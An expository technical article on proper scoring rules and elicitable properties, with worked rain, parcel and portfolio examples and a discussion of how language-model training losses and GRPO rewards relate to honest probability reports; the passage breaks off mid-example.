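# Proper scoring rules and training objectives that elicit honest distributions

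## Scores, reports and the difference between a distribution and its most likely outcome

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast by assigning a number to the reported probabilities and the outcome that followed. The rule is proper if reporting the probabilities she actually believes gives a forecaster the highest score she can expect. Meteorologists devised the first such rules in the mid-twentieth century to grade weather forecasts, and economists later used them to elicit people's beliefs.

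Developers train a language model by adjusting it to increase a score. The choice of score determines whether the best possible model would give each answer in the right proportion or give the most likely answer every time. If seven in ten patients recover from an illness, "recovers" is the most likely outcome, but a model that always gives that answer never reports the outcome for the other three.

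### An event with probability 0.7

Suppose rain follows seven out of ten mornings like this one, and a forecaster must state a probability q of rain today.

The most natural way to grade a forecaster is the linear score, which gives her the probability she placed on what happened. If she reports a probability q of rain, she gets q if it rains and 1 − q if it stays dry. When the chance of rain is 0.7, her average score is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest at q = 1. She averages 0.58 if she honestly reports 0.7 and 0.70 if she falsely claims certainty.

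The Brier loss is the squared difference between q and the outcome, with rain counting as 1 and dry weather as 0. Lower is better for a loss, unlike for a score. The average loss is 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which simplifies to 0.21 + (q − 0.7)². The 0.21 is the same for every report because it comes from the uncertainty of the weather. The remaining term is the extra loss from misreporting, which is zero only at q = 0.7.

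The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A report of 1 gives a dry day probability zero, so the loss is infinite on every dry day. Since three days in ten are dry, the expected loss is also infinite.

| Report q | Linear score (higher is better) | Brier loss (lower is better) | Log loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
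| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | infinite |

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows that the linear score, despite its intuitive appeal, is improper because it encourages forecasters to overstate the probability of the outcome they think most likely.

### The basic terms in symbols

Write P for the distribution a forecaster reports, Q for the distribution she believes, and y for the outcome. A scoring rule is a function S(P, y). Its expected value under Q is

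S(P, Q) = Σ_y Q(y) S(P, y).

The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. A rule that gives the same score whatever happens is proper, as Border points out in *Convexity and incentive design*, but not strictly proper, because every report does equally well. The zero-one score, which is 1 if the outcome to which the forecaster gave the highest probability occurs and 0 otherwise, is also proper but not strictly proper. In the rain example, every report above 0.5 scores 0.7 on average, so the honest report of 0.7 ties for best with reports such as 0.51 and 1. The Brier and log rules are strictly proper, and every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex function.

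Often nobody needs the whole distribution. A property is a feature computed from a distribution, such as its mean, a quantile, its variance or its mode, the mode being the single most probable outcome. A property Γ is elicitable if there is some loss L(r, y), applied to a report r of the property alone, whose expected value is lowest only at the true value:

Γ(Q) = argmin_r Σ_y Q(y) L(r, y).

Squared error elicits the mean in this sense. Over a finite list of answers, one of them most likely, a loss of 0 for the right answer and 1 for any other elicits the mode. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.7 expects to be wrong three times in ten if she says "rain" and seven times in ten if she says "dry", so she should say "rain". She would also say "rain" at 0.51 or 0.99, so her answer reveals almost nothing about her distribution beyond its mode.

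### Where the idea came from

Glenn Brier worked at the United States Weather Bureau, where the grading of forecasts had been contentious for decades. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that grading schemes drove forecasters to "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out what a formula rewards than to predict the weather. He proposed the quadratic score to prevent this. The statistician I. J. Good put forward the logarithmic score in 1952. John McCarthy, the designer of Lisp, followed in 1956, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit him with the first clear statement of propriety. In a later letter, McCarthy (1981) described the problem as paying a weatherman for his advice, where the first step is to find a payoff rule that makes him tell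 "his actual subjective probabilities". Leonard Savage used such rules in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Border finds Brier's argument hard to follow and notes that McCarthy stated his general theorem without a proof, which Hendrickson and Buehler supplied in 1971.

### Why calibration is not enough

A forecaster is calibrated if, for each probability q she states, the event happens on a fraction q of the occasions when she states it, so that Pr(Y = 1 | report = q) = q. Brier's colleagues were not calibrated in his series of 85 rain forecasts, where rain fell in only half of the cases given a probability of 0.8 or more.

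Calibration is inadequate as the only goal because a forecaster can easily achieve it without distinguishing one day from another. Suppose it rains on seven days out of ten. A forecaster who says 0.7 every day is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster says 1 on five days, all of which are rainy, and 0.4 on the other five, two of which are rainy. She is also perfectly calibrated, but only her forecasts help someone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The Brier loss is 0.21 for the constant forecast and 0.12 for hers.

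Gneiting and Raftery make the same point about climatological forecasts, which repeat the historical record for the date: they are calibrated by construction and often lack sharpness, meaning concentration on a few outcomes. Their advice is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. (Sharpening, in writing on language models, is something else: moving probability towards answers that are already probable, whether or not they are right.)

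Under a proper score, base rates are useful to a forecaster with no other knowledge. In Brier's worked example, it rains on three days out of ten, and lower scores are better. Always stating a 0.3 chance of rain scores 0.42, which is twice 0.21 because his formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain. Always stating 0.2 scores 0.44. Predicting the more common outcome, no rain, with certainty every day would score 0.60. The ten real forecasts in his table scored 0.19.

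### Four kinds of report from a language model

A weather forecaster reports a number, but a language model's report can take at least four different forms. A score that is proper for one form may be meaningless or improper for another.

The most direct report of a language model's distribution is its set of token probabilities. A model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary. Anyone with access to these probabilities can read off, for example, 0.7 for "yes" and score it with the log loss.

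Samples are what most users could collect. Put the same question to a model a hundred times and it may answer "yes" on seventy of them; these frequencies are its sampling distribution. The log loss suits a finite batch of samples badly, since a true answer that happened not to come up has frequency zero and costs an infinite amount. For numerical answers there is a better tool, the continuous ranked probability score, which in its loss form is

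E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are two independent samples and y is the truth. The first term charges for distance from the truth and the second gives credit for spread. Without the second term the best policy would be to repeat one number, the median, forever. Gneiting and Raftery note that random draws from the forecast are enough to estimate the whole expression. Something different happens if one simply gives each sample a point for being right. A model that answers "rain" with frequency q then earns 0.3 + 0.4q on average, which is the linear score over again.

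A model can also write a single answer with a stated confidence, such as "rain, 70%". The two-outcome Brier loss, applied to whether the answer was right, is proper for the confidence number, but it doesn't by itself make the model choose a good answer. Practitioners tend to distrust such reports. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls them "notoriously poorly calibrated".

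Last, a model can write out a list of answers with a probability for each, called its stated distribution. The two-outcome formula can reward dishonest reports here if it is applied only to the correct answer, giving the loss (1 − p_y)², where p_y is the probability reported for that answer. If three answers have true probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the report with the lowest expected loss is about 0.71, 0.14 and 0.14, which exaggerates the most likely answer. Brier's original formula sums the squared errors over every answer, so reporting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss.

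### How training turns a score into a model

Developers first train a language model on a large body of text. At each position, they compare the model's token probabilities with the token that comes next and adjust the model to reduce the log loss. This is maximum likelihood estimation, which Waghmare and Ziegel treat as one case of estimating a distribution by minimising a strictly proper score. The first stage of training therefore already has an honest distribution as its optimum, but it is the distribution of the text. If seven in ten documents complete a sentence with a false claim, the optimal model gives that claim a probability of 0.7.

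Later stages usually work by reward. The model now counts as a policy, written π(y | x): a probability distribution over the outputs y it may produce for a prompt x. A reward function r(x, y) assigns a number to each output, and the trainer adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward, the average of r over the policy's own samples. In mathematics and programming the reward is often just 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and maximising its expectation favours the most probable answer. Many developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, the model as it stood before reward training:

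J = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference model rarely produces. The constant β sets the weight of this penalty, which in practice is often small or zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) sets β to 0.001 and replaces the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) drops the penalty to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it.

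The algorithm in these three works is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or a variant of it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper alternative to methods that train a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO samples a group of G answers to the same question, grades them, and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

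where std is the standard deviation. The optimiser then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, with a limit on how much credit it gives for a change within one step.

With ten samples and seven correct, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is √0.21, about 0.46. Each correct answer has an advantage of about +0.65 and each wrong one about −1.53. If all ten are right or all ten are wrong, the rewards do not differ and the group contributes nothing. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, report that this happened in 44% of groups on a set of about 215,000 mathematics problems, with eight samples per group. The variant DAPO discards such groups. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies this division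 as a source of bias because it inflates the advantages on questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

Bay and Yearick fairly describe the repeated answers as measurements of the model's current uncertainty about a question. GRPO uses these measurements only to set a baseline and does not score the answer frequencies as a forecast. A correct answer in a mixed group has a positive advantage whether three or nine of the ten answers are correct.

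The method still suits competition problems with a single checkable answer, where only the most likely answer is needed. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that training with GRPO raised a model's average accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several sampled answers raised accuracy further, to 86.7%, because that answer, an estimate of the distribution's mode, was right more often than a typical sample.

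### The optimum and the trained model

A proof that an objective is proper shows that honest reporting is its optimum, but whether a particular trained model reports honestly still has to be tested empirically.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what "honest" means when a forecaster is trained instead of paid. McCarthy's weatherman already has beliefs, represented by Q, and a proper rule gives him a reason to disclose them. In training, Q is the distribution of outcomes in the data. The loss compares the model's reports with those outcomes and never with a belief, so the optimal model's reports match the outcome frequencies. This doesn't settle whether the reports also match anything inside the model that deserves to be called a belief.

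Training can also stop short of the optimum. Gneiting and Raftery cite a guarantee that estimates made with proper scores approach the truth as the number of observations grows without limit, provided the model can represent the truth. Waghmare and Ziegel observe that, with finite data, proper rules with the same optimum lead to different estimates, and these rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. In the rain example, where the true probability is 0.7, the Brier and log losses rank forecasts of 0.95 and 0.44 differently. The expected Brier loss is slightly lower for 0.95 (0.273 against 0.278), while the expected log loss is much lower for 0.44 (0.75 against 0.93).

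## How proper scoring rules are built and how they differ

The Brier and log rules are two of infinitely many strictly proper scoring rules, all of which can be built the same way. The construction starts with the average score an honest forecaster would receive at each possible belief, then derives the scores that make honesty her best choice.

### The tangent-line construction

The construction can repair the linear score from the rain example. Under that score, a forecaster who believes and reports a probability q of rain gets an average score of G(q) = q² + (1 − q)². The graph of G is U-shaped, with a height of 1 at both ends, where she is certain, and 0.5 in the middle. At q = 0.7, its height is 0.58 and its slope is 0.8.

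Suppose her score instead comes from the straight line that touches the curve at her forecast of 0.7. She receives the line's height at q = 1 if it rains and its height at q = 0 if it stays dry. These heights are 0.58 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.82 and 0.58 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.02, whereas the linear score gives 0.7 and 0.3. If the chance of rain really is 0.7, her average is still 0.58, but falsely claiming that rain is certain no longer raises it. The line that touches the curve at q = 1 has heights of 1 and −1, so that claim averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40.

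*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives the same payments of 0.82 and 0.02 as an example of the quadratic score. That score is 1 minus twice the squared error, so the repaired linear score is Brier's rule.

With more than two outcomes, the curve becomes a surface over all possible distributions and the line becomes a plane. The general formula is

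S(P, y) = G(P) + G′(P) · (e_y − P),

where e_y is the distribution that gives outcome y a probability of 1, and G′(P) lists the slopes of G at P, one for each outcome. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph, and strictly convex if the line stays above the graph except at its ends. The central theorem states that, over a finite list of outcomes, a scoring rule is proper exactly when it has this form for some convex G, and strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex. The scores must be finite, except that a forecaster may score minus infinity when something happens to which she gave zero probability.

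To prove that the formula gives a proper rule, suppose a forecaster believes Q and reports P. Averaging the vectors e_y with weights Q(y) gives back Q, so her expected score is

S(P, Q) = G(P) + G′(P) · (Q − P).

This is the height at Q of the plane that touches G at P. A convex surface is never below a plane that touches it, so the height is at most G(Q), which is what she would earn by reporting Q. If G is strictly convex, the plane touches the surface only at P, and she earns strictly less with any dishonest report.

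Conversely, every proper rule comes from a convex function, G(Q) = S(Q, Q). With the report P held fixed, S(P, Q) is an average with weights Q(y), so its graph is a flat plane. Because the rule is proper, G(Q) is the height of the highest such plane at Q, and the upper boundary of a set of planes is always convex. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) uses this argument to explain why truthful bidding in auctions also depends on convexity. The plane for report P meets G at P and never rises above it, so it is a tangent plane, and its height at e_y is S(P, y). If the rule is strictly proper, the plane for an even mixture M of two different beliefs lies strictly below G at both beliefs. G(M) is therefore less than the average of G at those beliefs, which makes G strictly convex.

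If G has a kink, several planes touch it there, and any of them can be used to build the score. The zero-one score comes from G(q) = max(q, 1 − q), which is V-shaped. All reports above 0.5 lie on the same arm of the V and share one tangent line, so they got the same score in the rain example.

Savage's 1971 paper gave the theorem its usual form. Gneiting and Raftery note that he called his representation "figurative", and they supply a rigorous version.

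The sum of proper scoring rules is also proper. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use this to grade language-model agents on multi-step tasks. At each step, the agent states its probability of eventually succeeding. They score every stated probability against the final outcome and add the scores with fixed positive weights. Honest reporting maximises each expected score, so it also maximises the expected sum. In tests on four benchmarks, recalibrating the stated probabilities could change this score substantially while barely changing measures that depend only on how the runs are ranked.

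Meteorologists often compute a "skill score" by dividing a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest improvement possible. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from hedging shrinks as the number of forecasts grows.

### What a misreport costs

The expected score a forecaster loses by reporting P when the truth is Q is the vertical gap between the surface and the plane:

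D_G(Q ‖ P) = S(Q, Q) − S(P, Q) = G(Q) − G(P) − G′(P) · (Q − P).

This gap is called the Bregman divergence of G. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) interprets it as the expected score lost either by lying about a belief or by honestly reporting a wrong one. The formula is the same for both, so we can't tell from a poor score whether the forecaster lied or was honestly wrong.

Changing the sign turns the score into a loss, which splits into two parts:

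expected loss = −G(Q) + D_G(Q ‖ P).

The first part, the entropy, is the uncertainty of the outcome itself, and no report can reduce it. The second is the reporting error. For Brier's rule summed over all outcomes, G(P) = Σ P(y)² − 1, and the slopes are 2P(y). Substituting these into the divergence gives

Σ Q(y)² − Σ P(y)² − 2 Σ P(y)(Q(y) − P(y)) = Σ (Q(y) − P(y))²,

the squared distance between the two distributions.

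For the log score, G(P) = Σ P(y) log P(y), with slopes log P(y) + 1. The 1s cancel because both distributions add up to 1, which leaves

Σ Q(y) log( Q(y) / P(y) ) = KL(Q ‖ P),

the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The truth comes first here and the model's report second. In the penalty used in reward training, KL(π ‖ π_ref), the trained model comes first. The order matters: KL(Q ‖ P) is infinite if the report leaves out something that can happen, while the penalty is infinite if the trained model produces something the reference model never would.

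In the rain example, reports of 0.5 and 0.9 have the same expected Brier loss. Reporting 0.5 raises the expected log loss 0.08 above its minimum, and reporting 0.9 raises it 0.15, so the log loss penalizes the overconfident report more.

The spherical score takes G(P) to be the length of P as a vector, ‖P‖ = √(Σ P(y)²), and the formula then gives S(P, y) = P(y)/‖P‖. Its expected value under Q is ‖Q‖ times the cosine of the angle between P and Q, which is highest when the two point in the same direction. Since the probabilities in each add up to 1, this happens only when P = Q. Multiplying every entry of P by the same positive constant leaves the score unchanged, so it also works for models whose outputs are only proportional to probabilities.

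Only some measures of distance can serve as the penalty for a misreport. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that Kullback-Leibler divergence is the only member of a large and popular class, which includes total variation and Hellinger distance, that corresponds to a proper rule. Savage found that, with two outcomes, a penalty that stays the same when the true and reported distributions are swapped must be proportional to the squared distance between them.

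Averaged over many occasions, the expected loss splits further, into miscalibration minus discrimination plus the uncertainty of the base rate. The earlier calibrated forecaster said 1 on five days and 0.4 on the other five. Because she was calibrated, her discrimination was the average squared distance of her forecasts from the base rate of 0.7, which is 0.09. Subtracting that from the base rate's uncertainty of 0.21 gives her loss of 0.12. If she had rounded every 0.4 down to 0, her discrimination would have been the same, but she would have added 0.08 of miscalibration. Her loss would then have been 0.20, barely better than the 0.21 for saying 0.7 every day.

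### Proper rules as mixtures of decisions

Strictly proper rules all have the same optimum, but they differ in how heavily they penalize each error. With two outcomes, these differences correspond to different decisions that people might base on the forecast.

Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day gives a loss of c, and going without one on a wet day gives a loss of 1 − c. If the chance of rain is p, the average loss is c(1 − p) with the umbrella and (1 − c)p without it, so carrying it is better when p is above c. Someone who trusts a reported probability q will carry the umbrella when q is at least c, and the loss from her decision is a proper loss for the report. It is not strictly proper, because any two reports on the same side of c give the same loss for the same outcome. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) notes that c = ½ gives half the ordinary zero-one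 loss.

Now imagine many users with different thresholds, and let w(c) be the weight on threshold c. Their combined costs are

L(q, rain) = ∫ from q to 1 of (1 − c) w(c) dc,

L(q, dry) = ∫ from 0 to q of c w(c) dc.

A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier loss, (1 − q)² and q². The weight 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the log loss, −log q and −log(1 − q). Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that, apart from technical conditions at jumps and endpoints, every proper rule for two outcomes is such a mixture. Such a rule is strictly proper when every interval of thresholds has some weight. For a smooth rule, w(c) is the second derivative of G, so the weight is largest where G bends most.

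If the truth is p and the report is q, only users whose threshold c is between p and q make the wrong choice, and each loses |c − p|. With a constant weight of 2, the total loss from the misreport is (q − p)².

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, organised many of the common rules into the beta family, with weights

w(c) = c^(α−1) (1 − c)^(β−1).

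Setting α = β = 1 gives the Brier loss, up to a constant factor. As α and β both shrink to zero, the rule approaches the log loss. As they grow together, the weight concentrates around ½ and the rule approaches the zero-one loss for a single decision. The loss is bounded when α and β are both positive. Setting α = β = −½ gives the rule behind boosting, a method of combining many weak classifiers. This rule puts even more weight near 0 and 1 than the log loss does. The spherical score also has a weight function, but it isn't in the family.

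| Rule (two outcomes) | Weight w(c) | At c = 0.5 | At c = 0.01 | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | (c² + (1 − c)²)^(−3/2) | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Log | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 4 | 101 | infinite |
| Boosting | (c(1 − c))^(−3/2) | 8 | 1,015 | infinite |
| Beta(2, 4) | 20c(1 − c)³ | 1.25 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, since multiplying a loss by a constant doesn't change which report is best. The spherical score has the most weight near the middle, the Brier loss has equal weight throughout, and the log loss has the most weight near 0 and 1. Suppose one forecaster reports 0.001 when the true probability is 0.01, and another reports 0.491 when it is 0.5. Both errors raise the expected Brier loss by the same amount, but the first raises the expected log loss by nearly ninety times as much as the second.

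Neyman and Roughgarden treat the choice between scoring rules as a value judgment about which probabilities need to be precise. The log loss is the natural choice if it matters whether a disaster has a chance of one in a hundred or one in a thousand. But it is sensitive to bad data. One mislabelled example to which a model gave a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the log loss, but at most 1 to the two-outcome Brier loss.

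The weights need not be symmetric. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) recommends an asymmetric weight for medical risk models when something is known about the relative harm of missed events and false alarms. Raghu and colleagues include Beta(2, 4) among the rules they test on agents. Its weight peaks at c = ¼, where missing an event is three times as bad as a false alarm. This rule penalizes a report of 0.4 when the truth is 0.2 about 21 times as heavily as a report of 0.9 when the truth is 0.7.

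When there are many outcomes, scoring rules can be built from more kinds of decision. *Pandora's Regret* (2026) builds a strictly proper rule from a search in which someone tests possible answers one at a time until she finds the right one. The best order starts with the answer that has the highest ratio of probability to test cost. The rule averages over random test costs, and a distribution that puts the answers in the wrong order makes the search more expensive.

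### Scoring numerical forecasts

The log, Brier and spherical scores ignore how close a wrong answer was. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, a forecaster who was certain of 21 scores no better than one who was certain of 30. The continuous ranked probability score solves this by applying the Brier loss to every yes/no question of the form "will the value be at most x?" and adding up the results:

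CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

F(x) is the reported probability of a value no greater than x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the true value y is no greater than x and 0 otherwise. Under this rule, the two temperature forecasts have losses of 1 and 10. A misreport raises the expected loss by the squared gap between the reported and true cumulative curves, integrated over all values. The energy score extends this rule to forecasts of several quantities at once.

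Because this loss has the same units as the quantity, questions with large and uncertain answers can dominate an average. Waghmare and Ziegel cite work by Bolin and Wallin, who proposed a scaled version for this reason. A change of units shifts the log loss by the same amount for every forecast, so it doesn't affect comparisons. However, the log loss for continuous quantities depends on probability density, which has no upper limit. In a 2005 forecasting competition, some target values were discrete, and contestants could improve their scores by placing tall, narrow spikes of density on them.

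No proper scoring rule can guarantee that a forecast with a good average score is right about extreme events. Waghmare and Ziegel report a theorem by Brehmer and Strokorb that, under weak conditions, for any distribution on the real line there is another with almost the same expected score but a different kind of tail. Putting more weight on extreme outcomes makes a rule more sensitive to them but doesn't remove this limitation.

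### Why only the log score is local

A score is local if it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose the first of three answers is correct. Reports of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4, 0) have the same log loss, 0.51, but their Brier losses are 0.24 and 0.32. A third report of (0.58, 0.21, 0.21) has a Brier loss of 0.26, lower than the second report's, even though it gives the correct answer a lower probability.

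The statistician José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability near the true value should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. Gneiting and Raftery consider this debatable, since atmospheric scientists have wanted to give credit for near misses.

A score is local if it depends on the forecast only through P(y), the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. With three or more outcomes, the only smooth, strictly proper local scores are the log score and versions that multiply it by a positive constant or add a fixed amount for each outcome.

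The proof for a single function s, with S(P, y) = s(P(y)), takes a few lines. Suppose the true probabilities of two outcomes are a and b. If the forecaster moves a tiny amount of probability from the second to the first, her expected score changes at the rate a·s′(a) − b·s′(b). Honesty is optimal only if this is zero, so

a·s′(a) = b·s′(b).

A third outcome can take up the remaining probability, so the equation must hold for every positive a and b that add up to less than 1. Any two values of b can be compared with the same small a, so p·s′(p) equals the same constant k for every p between 0 and 1. Then s′(p) = k/p, and s(p) = k log p plus a constant.

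With only two outcomes, b must be 1 − a. The equation then links s′(a) only to s′(1 − a), and many rules satisfy it, including Brier's. The same equation shows why applying the two-outcome Brier formula to the correct answer alone failed in the earlier three-answer example. There s(p) = −(1 − p)², so p·s′(p) is 0.48 at a probability of 0.6 and 0.32 at 0.2. Because the first value is larger, a forecaster can raise their expected score by moving probability from a less likely answer to the favourite.

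Locality is convenient when the outcomes are whole texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so its log loss is the sum of 20 terms, all of which the model computes anyway. The Brier loss also needs the sum of P(y)² over all 10⁹⁴ texts. Sampling can estimate that sum, but the loss would barely change when the model improved. If each of the 20 tokens has a probability of 0.1, the whole text has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Doubling the text's probability lowers the log loss by 0.69 but changes the Brier loss by an amount on the order of 10⁻²⁰.

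A developer can instead apply the Brier or spherical score to each token and add up the results. This requires sums over only the vocabulary, and the total score is still strictly proper for the distribution of each next token given the text before it. Waghmare and Ziegel mention that in 2024 Shao and colleagues explored the log, quadratic and spherical scores for training language models.

The disadvantage of local rules is that they give no credit for paraphrases. If the reference text is "Paris", any probability the model gives to "It is Paris" counts as wrong. The log loss elicits a distribution over exact strings, and the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. Rules like the continuous ranked probability score can give credit for similar texts, but they require a measure of how similar two texts are. If that measure treats two different answers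 as identical, no score based on it can elicit how the probability is divided between them.

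## Which properties of a distribution a loss can elicit

Forecasters often report a single number, such as tomorrow's temperature or next year's inflation, instead of a distribution. A loss L(r, y) scores the report r against the outcome y. The best report depends on the loss as well as on the forecaster's beliefs.

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2010) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset to show how much it matters that a forecast suits the loss used to score it. One forecaster knew the process behind the values and forecast the true mean each day. An optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lowest squared error. But the pessimist narrowly beat her on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and easily beat her on percentage error, while the optimist won on relative error, which divides the size of the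 miss by the forecast. She lost on these three because she always reported the mean, which only squared error elicits among the four losses. When she reported the best number for each loss instead, she won under all four.

The same issue arises in machine learning. Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Elicitation and Identification of Properties* that the elicitable properties are exactly those a model can learn by minimising an average loss over data.

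### What familiar losses elicit

Suppose a parcel arrives after 1 day with probability 0.4, after 2 days with probability 0.3 and after 3 days with probability 0.2. With probability 0.1 it goes astray and takes 24 days. How long should a forecaster say it will take?

Under squared loss, she should report the mean. If μ is the mean, the expected loss of a report r is

E(r − Y)² = (r − μ)² + E(Y − μ)²,

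because the cross term averages to zero. The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the best report is μ, which is 4 days here. No parcel ever takes 4 days.

Under absolute loss, |r − y|, raising r by a tiny amount h increases the loss by h for every outcome at or below r and reduces it by h for every outcome above r. The best report therefore has half the probability on each side, so it is the median, 2 days. If stray parcels took 240 days instead of 24, the median would still be 2, but the mean would rise to 25.6.

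The tilted absolute loss charges α for each day the report is too low and 1 − α for each day it is too high. Let F(r) be the probability of an outcome no greater than r. Raising r by h changes the expected loss by

h[(1 − α)F(r) − α(1 − F(r))] = h[F(r) − α],

so she should raise her report until F(r) reaches α. That point is the α-quantile. With α = 0.8, a report that is a day too low costs four times as much as one that is a day too high, and the best report is 3 days.

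The 0/1 loss, which is 1 for any wrong report and 0 for a correct one, again elicits the mode, because its expected value, 1 − Q(r), is lowest when r is the most probable outcome. The parcel's mode is 1 day.

| Loss | Property it elicits | Best report for the parcel, in days |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | mean | 4 |
| Absolute | median | 2 |
| Tilted absolute, α = 0.8 | 0.8-quantile | 3 |
| Tilted squared, α = 0.8 | 0.8-expectile | 8.6 |
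| 0/1 | mode | 1 |
| 0/1 with a tolerance of 1 day | midpoint of the most probable 2-day interval | 2 |
| Percentage error (miss divided by outcome) | median after weighting each outcome y by 1/y | 1 |
| Relative error (miss divided by report) | median after weighting each outcome y by y | 24 |

An expectile is like a quantile but also depends on how far the outcomes are from it, which is why the rare 24-day delay raises it so much.

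The last two rows follow from Gneiting's general result that multiplying a loss by a weight that depends on the outcome elicits the same property of a reweighted distribution. Percentage error gives the most weight to small outcomes, so the one-day delivery gets 64% of the total. Businesses that grade forecasts this way therefore encourage low ones. In the three most recent business surveys that Gneiting lists, 44% to 52% of respondents used percentage error. He also describes the United States Census Bureau's plan to judge its population estimates by both squared error and percentage error. He calls minimising both an impossible task because they elicit different properties. He advises telling forecasters in advance either the loss or the property they should report.

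Several losses can elicit the same property. The losses that elicit the mean are essentially the Bregman divergences, φ(y) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(y − r), with φ strictly convex. Setting φ(y) = y² gives squared error. For positive quantities, φ(y) = −log y gives y/r − log(y/r) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of outcome to report. Both |r − y| and, for positive quantities, |log r − log y| elicit the median. The mode does not allow this variety. Gneiting's *When is the mode functional the Bayes classifier?* (2017) showed that, under some assumptions about the penalties for errors, the mode is the best answer only if every error carries the same penalty.

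With the losses above for the mean, a report further from the true value on the same side always has a higher expected loss. The 0/1 loss does not rank wrong reports this way. A report of 4 days is closer to the parcel's mode than a report of 24 days but has a higher expected loss, because it is never right.

### Mixtures of distributions

Some properties have no loss that elicits them. The simplest way to show this is to look at the property's level sets. A level set contains all the distributions that share one value of the property, such as all those with a mean of 4. It is convex if every mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. (Tossing a coin to decide which of two distributions an outcome will come from gives a mixture of the two.)

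Kent Osband showed in his 1985 doctoral thesis that every elicitable property has convex level sets. To prove it, suppose a loss L elicits Γ, and two distributions Q₁ and Q₂ both have the value r. Let s be any other report. Under the mixture λQ₁ + (1 − λ)Q₂, with λ between 0 and 1, the expected loss of s is

λ E₁L(s, Y) + (1 − λ) E₂L(s, Y),

where E₁ and E₂ are averages under Q₁ and Q₂. Replacing s with r lowers both terms, since r is the only best report under each distribution. So r is also the only best report under the mixture, and the mixture has the value r.

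The variance fails this test. An outcome that is certain to be 0 has a variance of 0, and so does an outcome that is certain to be 1. An even mixture of these two distributions has a variance of 1/4. A loss that elicits the variance would have to make 0 the best report for both distributions, and by the proof above it would also make 0 the best report for the mixture. So no loss that scores a report against a single outcome can train a model to report only a variance.

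Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, draw the level sets for an outcome that can be −1, 0 or 1. Every distribution over these outcomes is a point in a triangle. The level sets of the mean are parallel straight lines across the triangle, while those of the variance are curved. The squared mean has level sets made of two separate line segments, because means of 0.5 and −0.5 give the same square. Neither the variance nor the squared mean is elicitable, but the squared mean can be computed from the mean, and the variance from the means of Y and Y², all of which are elicitable.

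Expected shortfall, a popular measure of financial risk, also fails. It is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. Gneiting proved that it isn't elicitable with an example like the following, in millions of dollars:

- Portfolio A loses nothing with probability 0.9, 2 with probability 0.05 and 10 with probability 0.05. The average over its worst 10% is 6.
- Portfolio B loses 4 with probability 0.9 and 6 with probability 0.1. The average over its worst 10% is also 6.
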